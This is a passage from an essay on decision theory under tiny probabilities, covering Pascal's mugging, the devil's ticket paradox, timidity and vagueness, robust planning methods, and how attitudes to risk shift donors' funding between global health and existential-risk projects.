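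Chappell worried that this was a cop-out, because any dispositions Schwitzgebel has that cover all these cases will have one of the three features. Schwitzgebel replied that he need not commit himself before the devil turns up. There might or might not be a most reasonable thing to do then, and if there is, he cannot know it now. Meeting the devil would upset so many of his assumptions that he doesn't know how he would react. He isn't sure that he would still be the same person after 10⁵⁰⁰ years, or that years of life simply add up.

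This seems right about what one has to decide today. But if there is a most reasonable choice between any two tickets, whether or not anyone knows it, then those choices have one of the three features, and Schwitzgebel has only declined to guess which. His doubts about very long lives also don't apply to other goods. In Beckstead and Thomas's raffle, each life that a machine saves is an ordinary one, so there is no question about who is living it. And Pascal can't put off his decision, because the mugger has already made the offer.

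### Gaps and solutions

Chappell's earlier post, *Puzzles for Everyone*, makes the general case. People often treat these paradoxes as problems for utilitarianism, the view that one should produce as much well-being as possible. Erik Hoel, for example, described Beckstead and Thomas's paper as being about how poorly utilitarianism handles long shots, although the first sentence of its abstract is about every theory. Chappell argues that any complete moral theory needs some account of helping others and of acting under uncertainty, so it will meet the same paradoxes. In his view, utilitarians look worse only because they have given an answer, while their critics often give none and so leave the paradoxes unsolved.

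The same reply works against Hilton if one puts expected value in the place of utilitarianism.

One of Chappell's examples shows that declining to take sides can have unwelcome consequences. Some philosophers hold that adding happy people makes the world neither better nor worse. They hope to avoid the conclusion that an enormous population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one in utopia. But their view implies that a future utopia is no better than a barren rock. It also implies that utopia is no better than the enormous population, since it leaves the two "on a par". Someone who declines to rank gambles should likewise expect to call some gambles "no better" than others when she would rather call them better.

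Chappell doesn't claim to have a solution. He thinks giving up transitivity means giving up on a coherent account of uncertain choices. He hopes that changes to the theory of value will let us avoid at least some reckless gambles, but he is far from confident.

### Stopping at random

*puzzles for some*, a reply to Chappell, proposes drawing balls from an urn to determine how many of the devil's tickets to take. The writer would take one more ticket after each black ball and stop at the first ball of another colour, and so would never have to judge that the next ticket is worse.

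Suppose nine-tenths of the balls are black. The person on her deathbed then takes nine tickets on average, and her final ticket has about a 99.1 percent chance of working. But if she took exactly nine tickets and stopped, she would have the same chance of living a billion years. With the urn, there is a one in ten chance that the first ball ends the game and leaves her with her single year.

One reader asked what randomising adds to the strategy of taking exactly N tickets. Both strategies avoid near-certain death and involve turning down a ticket that looks better. The writer conceded that taking exactly N is probably preferable. Chappell said he would probably take exactly N too, though he was still puzzled about how to justify not taking one more.

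The urn is also an odd choice for someone who wants to avoid extreme gambles. If the devil never runs out of tickets, each ticket is 0.9 times as likely to be reached as the one before and has 9.99 times the expected value. The urn's expected number of years is therefore infinite, as in the St. Petersburg game, and someone who counted every year equally would prefer it to any fixed number of tickets.

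The writer's more radical defence is to deny having any preferences among gambles that hold in every context. On this view, one prefers some certain outcomes to others and uses a procedure to cope with uncertainty. One judges a procedure by whether one would recommend it to every rational agent with the same values in the same situation. The writer accepts the startling consequence that they can't call a gamble better than the present if it almost certainly leads to utopia but has a tiny chance of leading to something marginally worse than the present. They can say only that it is better with some probability and worse with some probability.

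This is consistent, but few people could live by it, since every medical treatment has some chance of making things better and some chance of making them worse. It is also hard to reconcile with recommending a strategy for the devil's offers. Taking nine tickets is a gamble, with a 99.1 percent chance of a billion years, and so is taking all 50,000. Saying that the first serves one's ends better ranks the two gambles, at least while both are on offer. If the ranking holds only in that context, the writer needs to say when a context ends. Otherwise the devil can return every minute to offer a single new swap, and it will be accepted each time.

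In a comment on the post, Chappell suggested that its writer was not answering the decision theorists' question. Decision theorists want a criterion for which gambles are worth taking, and the writer denies that we need one.

### Which comparisons to leave out

Chappell also wondered whether refusing to rank every pair of gambles is a form of non-transitivity. By Beckstead and Thomas's definitions, the answer depends on which comparison is missing. If the person on her deathbed says that each of the 50,000 swaps is an improvement but won't say whether the last ticket is better than the certain year, her ranking is non-transitive. Suppose instead that she won't say whether some swap is an improvement, and that the devil can't change this by adding years to the next ticket or by lowering the probability in smaller steps. She is then timid, because timidity requires only that the ticket she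 holds be "no worse" than the next one.

Refusing to rank is therefore a way of being timid rather than a fourth way out, though it may be the least objectionable way. Someone with a limit on utility thinks that some of the swaps are mistakes, whereas someone who leaves them unranked denies only that they are improvements, and may accept or refuse them.

Leaving one swap unranked won't make her views consistent if she also believes that the certain year is better than ticket 50,000. Suppose she leaves only the swap from ticket 700 to ticket 701 unranked and counts all the others as improvements. Ticket 700 is then better than the year, the year is better than ticket 50,000, and ticket 50,000 is better than ticket 701. By transivity, ticket 700 is better than ticket 701, which contradicts her leaving that swap unranked. Her views are consistent if she leaves a second swap unranked, such as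 the one from ticket 10,000 to ticket 10,001.

| Tickets | Chance of working | Compared with the certain year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 700 | From 99.9 percent down to about a half | Better |
| 701 to 10,000 | From about a half down to 1 in 22,000 | Neither better nor worse |
| 10,001 to 50,000 | Lower still | Worse |

This seems close to what most people would say about the tickets. If Pascal ranks long shots like the mugger's with the tickets in the bottom row, he can also say that paying would be a mistake, which is a stronger claim than that he may refuse.

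Beckstead and Thomas's example of the distant galaxies was meant as an objection to anyone who denies that the large project is better, and it still applies to a person who leaves the two projects unranked. Her view is less strange than one that requires choosing the small project, but she has to treat the choice as open in some case of this kind.

She could also swap her way down the table to the last ticket, which she ranks below the year she started with. She may accept ticket 701, since she doesn't think it worse than ticket 700. Each swap from there to ticket 10,000 improves her position. She may then accept ticket 10,001 for the same reason she accepted ticket 701, and each swap after that is again an improvement. Tarsney's rule prevents this by making each choice settle an agent's preferences from then on. By taking ticket 701, she commits herself to ranking it at least as high as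 ticket 700, and she must therefore rank ticket 10,000 above ticket 10,001. So she stops at ticket 10,000, with a 99.995 percent chance of dying tonight.

The rule keeps her consistent, but she needs some further judgement to stop at a sensible point. Tarsney makes a similar concession about agents who resist long shots for as long as consistency allows. He says that resisting them this long might be unreasonable, though it is not obviously irrational, and that he has given no reason to prefer such a view to fanaticism apart from how counterintuitive fanaticism is.

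### A boundary nobody can locate

Nobody could defend a line at exactly ticket 700. Schwitzgebel would say there is no exact line, and he compares the failure of formal models here to their failure with vague words. Thomas (*Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, 2021) shows how one can accept an inexact line and still have an ordinary transitive ranking.

Imagine 1,000 people in a row, from 2.5 metres tall down to about 1.5 metres, each a millimetre shorter than the one before. The first person is clearly tall and the last is not, yet a single millimetre never seems to make the difference. According to one popular theory of vagueness, there are many acceptable ways to make the word "tall" precise, and a statement is true only if it holds on all of them. On each of them someone is the last tall person, but who that is varies. It is therefore true that someone is the last tall person,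 although it isn't true of anyone in particular.

"Better" may be vague in the same way. On each acceptable way of making it precise, some swap is not an improvement, but which swap varies. If these swaps were spread evenly between tickets 700 and 10,000, the claim that any given swap in that range is an improvement would be true on all but about one in 9,300 of the ways of making "better" precise. Thomas suggests that people may find it hard to tell such nearly true claims from true ones. A conclusion drawn from a few of these claims will still be nearly true, but one drawn from thousands may be false.

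This explains why everyone is tempted to say that the second of two neighbouring tickets is better. If the tickets simply can't be ranked, it is unclear why people wouldn't as easily say that the second is worse. Thomas's own main example is about trading the intensity of a pleasure for its duration, and he leaves open how many arguments of this type vagueness explains.

If vagueness explains this case, Schwitzgebel can keep his inexact boundary without giving up formal theory. But he would be accepting a form of timidity, because on every way of making "better" precise, some replacement machine in the raffle is no improvement. Vagueness explains why nobody can say which machine that is, but it doesn't make refusing the machine any more attractive.

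### What a good procedure leaves open

Planners with real decisions to make may feel that they can do without a general theory of choice. London depends on a wall to hold back the Thames, and climate change means that the city needs a taller one. The Thames Estuary 2100 Project had to work out how high to build the wall for it to last until 2100. A low wall risks a catastrophe, an unnecessarily high one wastes taxpayers' money, and climate models are unreliable about local conditions so far ahead. With Robust Decision Making, planners can test different heights against many combinations of water levels and urban development, add new designs in response to the results, and repeat the process.

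Thorstad, who uses this example in a summary of his work on institutional decisions, argues that such a method is a procedure, specifically a heuristic for institutions, rather than a new criterion of rightness that would rival traditional theories of what one ought to do. Planners who use it leave out some relevant information, and much of the method concerns how to search for options and build and revise models. He also warns against turning successful procedures into criteria of rightness. People often do fairly well by choosing the default option, but nobody should conclude that being the default makes an option right.

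He distinguishes the problems to which people can apply a heuristic from those where it is rational to do so. The technology company Cisco had a rule of buying only companies with 75 or fewer employees, at least 75 percent of them engineers. A company in another industry could follow the same rule but might have no reason to if it has less use for engineers. Likewise, Pascal can put the mugger's threat into a planner's table, and if he then minimises his largest regret, he will pay. A defender of robust methods can answer that they are not meant for problems like the mugging.

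That is a fair answer, but we can't say which problems a heuristic suits without some idea of what counts as a good result. People mostly agree that they want fewer floods at a lower cost, but they disagree about whether keeping a wallet is better than a tiny chance of 10¹⁸ happy days, and past results can't settle that. If Thorstad is right, the methods Hilton admires are compatible with expected value as the criterion of a right choice, and equally with rival criteria. Members of an organisation may have an excellent procedure that leads them to turn every mugger away, and still disagree about whether this is right or what makes it so.

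Chappell thinks that question needs an answer because he regards answering it as a central task of decision theory. *puzzles for some* treats judgements about particular cases, and procedures for handling them, as enough until someone shows that they conflict. Schwitzgebel allows that each case may have an answer but sees no need for a theory that provides all of them. Hilton takes no position on what the ideal aim of a decision is.

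I think Schwitzgebel is right that a person who meets one mugger on one night can refuse without a theory and not be irrational. It is harder to do without a theory when writing rules for others to follow, because the rules have to be chosen in advance. Yudkowsky's original worry was about a machine that strictly follows a formula, which its designers would have to choose before any mugger appeared. People who run institutions are in a similar position. Thorstad observes that institutions face higher stakes than individuals and have a greater need to explain their decisions. A foundation that rejects a long shot owes the applicants a fuller explanation than that funding it would not have been reasonable.

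## Which real decisions depend on the answer

Some people who apply to foundations for money hope to make human extinction slightly less likely. They sometimes argue for their projects by multiplying a small probability by the number of people who might live in the future. If the reasons for refusing the mugger also count against these applicants, the choice of decision rule affects which projects foundations fund.

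### A mugger without magic

Balfour, in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, imagines a stranger in a pub who asks one of Pascal's descendants to buy him a pint. The stranger hands over published research suggesting that the Earth will stay habitable for about a billion years, which leaves room for around ten quadrillion future lives. He then says that a secret organisation is about to release a disease that will kill everyone. The brewery that makes this beer also develops vaccines, he says, but it is £2 short on its electricity bill. Pascal gives the plague a credence of one in a billion. If the plague is real, he gives the brewery story one in a million:

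10⁻⁹ (plague) × 10⁻⁶ (brewery) × 10¹⁶ (future lives) = 10 lives.

Pascal objects that humanity will very probably die out early anyway. He puts the chance at 99 percent, which cuts the value of the pint to a tenth of a life, and then he buys it. (At 20,000 days to a life, that is 2,000 days, although Balfour's mugger claims only 200.)

This mugger is harder to dismiss because nothing in his story is supernatural. Diseases, breweries and unpaid bills fit our ordinary picture of the world, so Pascal can't ignore them as outlandish in Kaczmarek's sense. Pascal can also check the research behind the size of the payoff.

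But the mugger can't raise a payoff at will if it comes from research. In *How to think about an uncertain future*, Hilton estimates that about £3,000 can save a child's life in a poor country. At that price, £2 saves 1/1,500 of a life, so on Pascal's figures the pint does 150 times as much good as a donation. If Pascal gave the brewery story a probability of one in a billion instead of one in a million, the pint would be worth only 0.0001 lives, and the donation would do nearly seven times as much good. The mugger couldn't then offer a larger number unless he included people on other planets. Pascal can therefore refuse him on the basis of doubt alone, but he has to judge a very small probability to within a factor of about 150.

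Balfour's mugger has a second argument, which doesn't involve a stranger. Pascal is choosing between two grocery shops, and on the way to the first he would pass an important diplomatic building, where he might crash into an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal answers that the first shop has calming blue packaging, while the other's is a fierce orange that might one day provoke a politician into a rash decision, so he suggests treating the two risks as equal. The mugger gives the familiar reply that they are unlikely to cancel exactly. With 10¹⁴ lives at stake after Pascal's correction for early extinction, a difference in risk of one in 100 trillion between the shops equals one life in expectation.

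One of two shops may well have a much higher expected value than the other, but nobody can find out which. The choice of decision procedure hardly matters here, because any sensible person will go to the shop with the better groceries.

### One in a million

The most common defence of work to prevent extinction is that its chance of success isn't tiny like the chance that the mugger will keep his promise. According to *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, Greaves and MacAskill compare this work to wearing a helmet or a seat belt. Cycling 35 miles or driving 500 carries about a one-in-a-million chance of death, and nobody calls these precautions fanatical. They think we can affect the distant future with probabilities well above one in a million.

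Some professions work on risks with probabilities this low. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and fatal crashes from engine failure are far rarer, yet airlines train every pilot to handle an engine failure. Astronomers look for asteroids large enough to end civilisation, although the chance of a collision this century is perhaps one in a million or less.

The difference between one in a million and one in 10²⁰ is easy to underestimate. If all eight billion people alive each took a one-in-a-million chance, about 8,000 of them would succeed. If they each took a one-in-10²⁰ chance every second, they would wait about 400 years, on average, for one success. Someone can refuse the second kind of gamble without refusing the first.

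### The catastrophe and the contribution

"We" may be able to affect the future with a probability well above one in a million, but a single donor usually can't. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that a pandemic will kill everyone this century, and that a $1 billion programme would cut this risk by a tenth. A donor gives the programme $10,000, a hundred-thousandth of its budget. If each dollar does equal good, the probability that this donation prevents extinction is

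10⁻² (catastrophe) × 10⁻¹ (share the programme removes) × 10⁻⁵ (donor's share) = 10⁻⁸.

People who disagree about whether the cause is Pascalian may be looking at different probabilities. The catastrophe is about as likely as many things people insure against, but the donor's own chance of preventing it is one in 100 million.

On these invented figures, the donor can justify the gift without counting future people. Eight billion people are alive now, so a 10⁻⁸ chance of saving them is worth 80 lives, while the same sum given to a malaria charity would save about three. If the programme would remove only a thousandth of the risk, the donation would be worth 0.8 lives, and the donor would have to count future people to prefer it.

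Voting works the same way. In a closely contested state, one vote has perhaps a one-in-10-million chance of deciding a US presidential election. If the better candidate would make 300 million people better off by $100 each, the expected benefit of the vote is $3,000. Although each voter's chance is small, voters together are certain to decide the election.

The mugger's offer has no such collective version, because his story would be no more likely to be true if a million people paid him. One reader of a post by Daniel Kokotajlo proposed a test based on this, under which we would ignore chances of averting extinction so small that humanity couldn't secure enough of them to have a reasonable hope of survival.

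Ten million independent grants, each with a one-in-10-million chance of success, would give a 63 percent chance that at least one succeeds. If each had a one-in-a-trillion chance, that would fall to about 1 in 100,000. The test separates the pandemic programme from the mugger quite well, but someone has to decide how much hope is reasonable, as with Sotala's lifetime threshold.

### Reasons for refusing that also count against long shots

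Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Utilities*, starts from the worry that anyone who refuses the mugger should also refuse to fund work to prevent extinction. He first argues that paying the mugger probably doesn't maximise expected utility. A donation to a malaria charity might also save an astronomical number of lives through some strange chain of events, and he thinks this is more likely than that the mugger is telling the truth. This argument gives a reason to refuse the mugger but leaves open the wider question of how much weight to give remote possibilities of vast value.

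Kokotajlo sorts responses to that problem into seven groups. Two concern probabilities (ignoring the small ones, or arguing that they shrink fast enough), two concern utilities (limiting them, or arguing that they grow slowly enough), and three concern the decision rule (weighting outcomes by risk, letting remote possibilities cancel out, or relying on intuition). He prefers a limit on utility, though he considers every option controversial.

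A project's chance of success mostly determines whether these views count against it. The table compares saving one life for certain with a project that might make 10⁴⁰ happy lives possible. The threshold and the limit are Kokotajlo's examples.

| Rule | Chance of success 1 in 10 million | Chance of success 1 in 10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value without a limit | Fund the project | Fund the project |
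| Ignore chances below one in a trillion | Fund the project | Save the life |
| Count 10⁴⁰ lives as only 10¹⁰ times as good as one | Fund the project (worth 1,000 lives) | Save the life (project worth 0.001) |

A donor who is cautious in Buchak's sense needs to know both how likely a good future already is and how much the project would change that likelihood. With r(p) = p² and the limit in the last row, a project that raises the chance of a good future from zero to one in 10 million is worth only 0.0001 lives, so the donor saves the life instead. But if the chance is already 50 percent and the project adds one in 10 million, the project is worth 1,000 lives again.

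Kokotajlo concludes that it is hard to find a view that counts against projects to protect the long-term future without also counting against seat belts, voting or safer nuclear reactors. This is persuasive as long as the probabilities are similar. Someone who thinks a project's chance of success is one in 10 trillion can reject it and still wear a seat belt. Their dispute with the project's supporters is then about the facts rather than decision theory. According to a summary of *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Kosonen similarly concludes that ignoring small probabilities does not undermine the case for prioritising the distant future.

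### Broad preparation and the worst case

In *How to think about an uncertain future*, Hilton expects a wider set of tools to change what people do for the long-term future more than whether they care about it. He predicts that people would put more effort into broad ways of shaping the future and less into specific risks. They would watch for signs that their plans should change, and build general skills, such as designing risk management policy, instead of specialising in one technology. He compares this to playing for a good position in chess without planning the whole game. He also sees little use in estimating how many people will ever live, since it is already clear that the future is big enough to matter.

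Hilton doubted that any of this would greatly weaken the case for caring about the long run, partly because most methods for managing uncertainty encourage people to prevent extreme risks. But he also wanted strong evidence for unusual claims. He wrote that if he had to choose immediately between funding technical research on AI safety and an effective charity in the developing world, he would give to the charity. So his tools do affect his own donations, even though he shares many of the longtermists' concerns.

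Worst-case reasoning could strengthen concern for the distant future while changing its aim. Maximin focuses on the worst possible outcome, which may not be extinction. Pettigrew, in *Should Longtermists Recommend Hastening Extinction Rather Than Delaying It?*, points out that a long future might contain vast misery as well as vast happiness. Preventing extinction could make both more likely.

Suppose the chances are 50 percent for extinction, 30 percent for a long happy future and 20 percent for a long miserable one, with values of 0, 1 and −1. A project lowers the chance of extinction to 40 percent and raises the other two in proportion, to 36 and 24 percent. The expected value rises from 0.10 to 0.12, so someone who maximises expected value supports the project. For Buchak's cautious agent with r(p) = p², the values are:

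- without the project, −1 + 0.8² + 0.3² = −0.27
- with the project, −1 + 0.76² + 0.36² ≈ −0.29

She opposes the project, although she agrees about every probability and value. She would still support work that made a long future less likely to be miserable. If misery were less likely, she might support both, so her decision depends on how likely misery is, which nobody can estimate with much confidence.

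### What attitudes to risk do to a donor's money

In May 2026, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares charitable causes, launched a fund that divides donations among global health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes. Its model scores each recipient under several worldviews, which combine moral views with attitudes to risk.

Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* gives an example in which only the donor's attitude to risk varies. The donor has $10 million, cares only about humans and gives some weight to the far future. The donor is either risk-neutral, and so maximises expected value, or "upside skeptical". A sceptical donor counts a grant's possible results in full up to the 97.5th percentile, gives those at the 99th percentile 1 percent of their normal weight, and ignores those above the 99.9th.

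| Recipient | Risk-neutral score | Upside-sceptical score |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio (biosecurity) | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Nuclear weapons policy fund | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
| AI safety fund | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell (global health) | 20,024 | 19,796 |

The risk-neutral donor gives all $10 million to Sentinel Bio, while the sceptical donor, who has the same moral views and evidence, gives it all to GiveWell.

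The negative scores arise because the sceptical donor discounts a grant's best possible results but gives the worst full weight. Under Beckstead and Thomas's tail discounting, both extremes count for less. Discounting only the best results favours inaction wherever a grant might do either enormous good or enormous harm. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* acknowledges that discounting the top 2.5 percent is a judgement call and that another threshold would have produced different results.

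A donor who is 80 percent confident in the sceptical view and 20 percent confident in the risk-neutral one must also choose how to combine them. If the donor splits the money in proportion to confidence, GiveWell gets $8 million and Sentinel Bio gets $2 million. If the donor averages the views' scores instead, Sentinel Bio gets everything, because a fifth of 10³¹ is still enormous. Averaging gives this result whenever the donor's confidence in the risk-neutral view is above about 4.4 percent, a threshold calculated from Rethink Priorities' figures. Splitting the money limits how much the largest number can influence the decision, much as Karnofsky's cluster thinking does.

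The kind of risk aversion can matter as much as the amount. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* found that one kind makes people more inclined to help insects, while two others suggest the opposite. Insects are very numerous but may feel nothing. People who mainly want to avoid the worst state of the world will worry that insects are suffering in huge numbers, while those who mainly want to avoid wasting money will worry that helping insects achieves nothing.

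According to Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions*, approaches to risk matter at least as much as cost-effectiveness in deciding where to give, and even slight risk aversion supports a more varied portfolio than putting everything into AI risk. Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund* combines 14 worldviews and distributed more than $700,000 in its first round. Its May 2026 split gave 46 percent to animal welfare.
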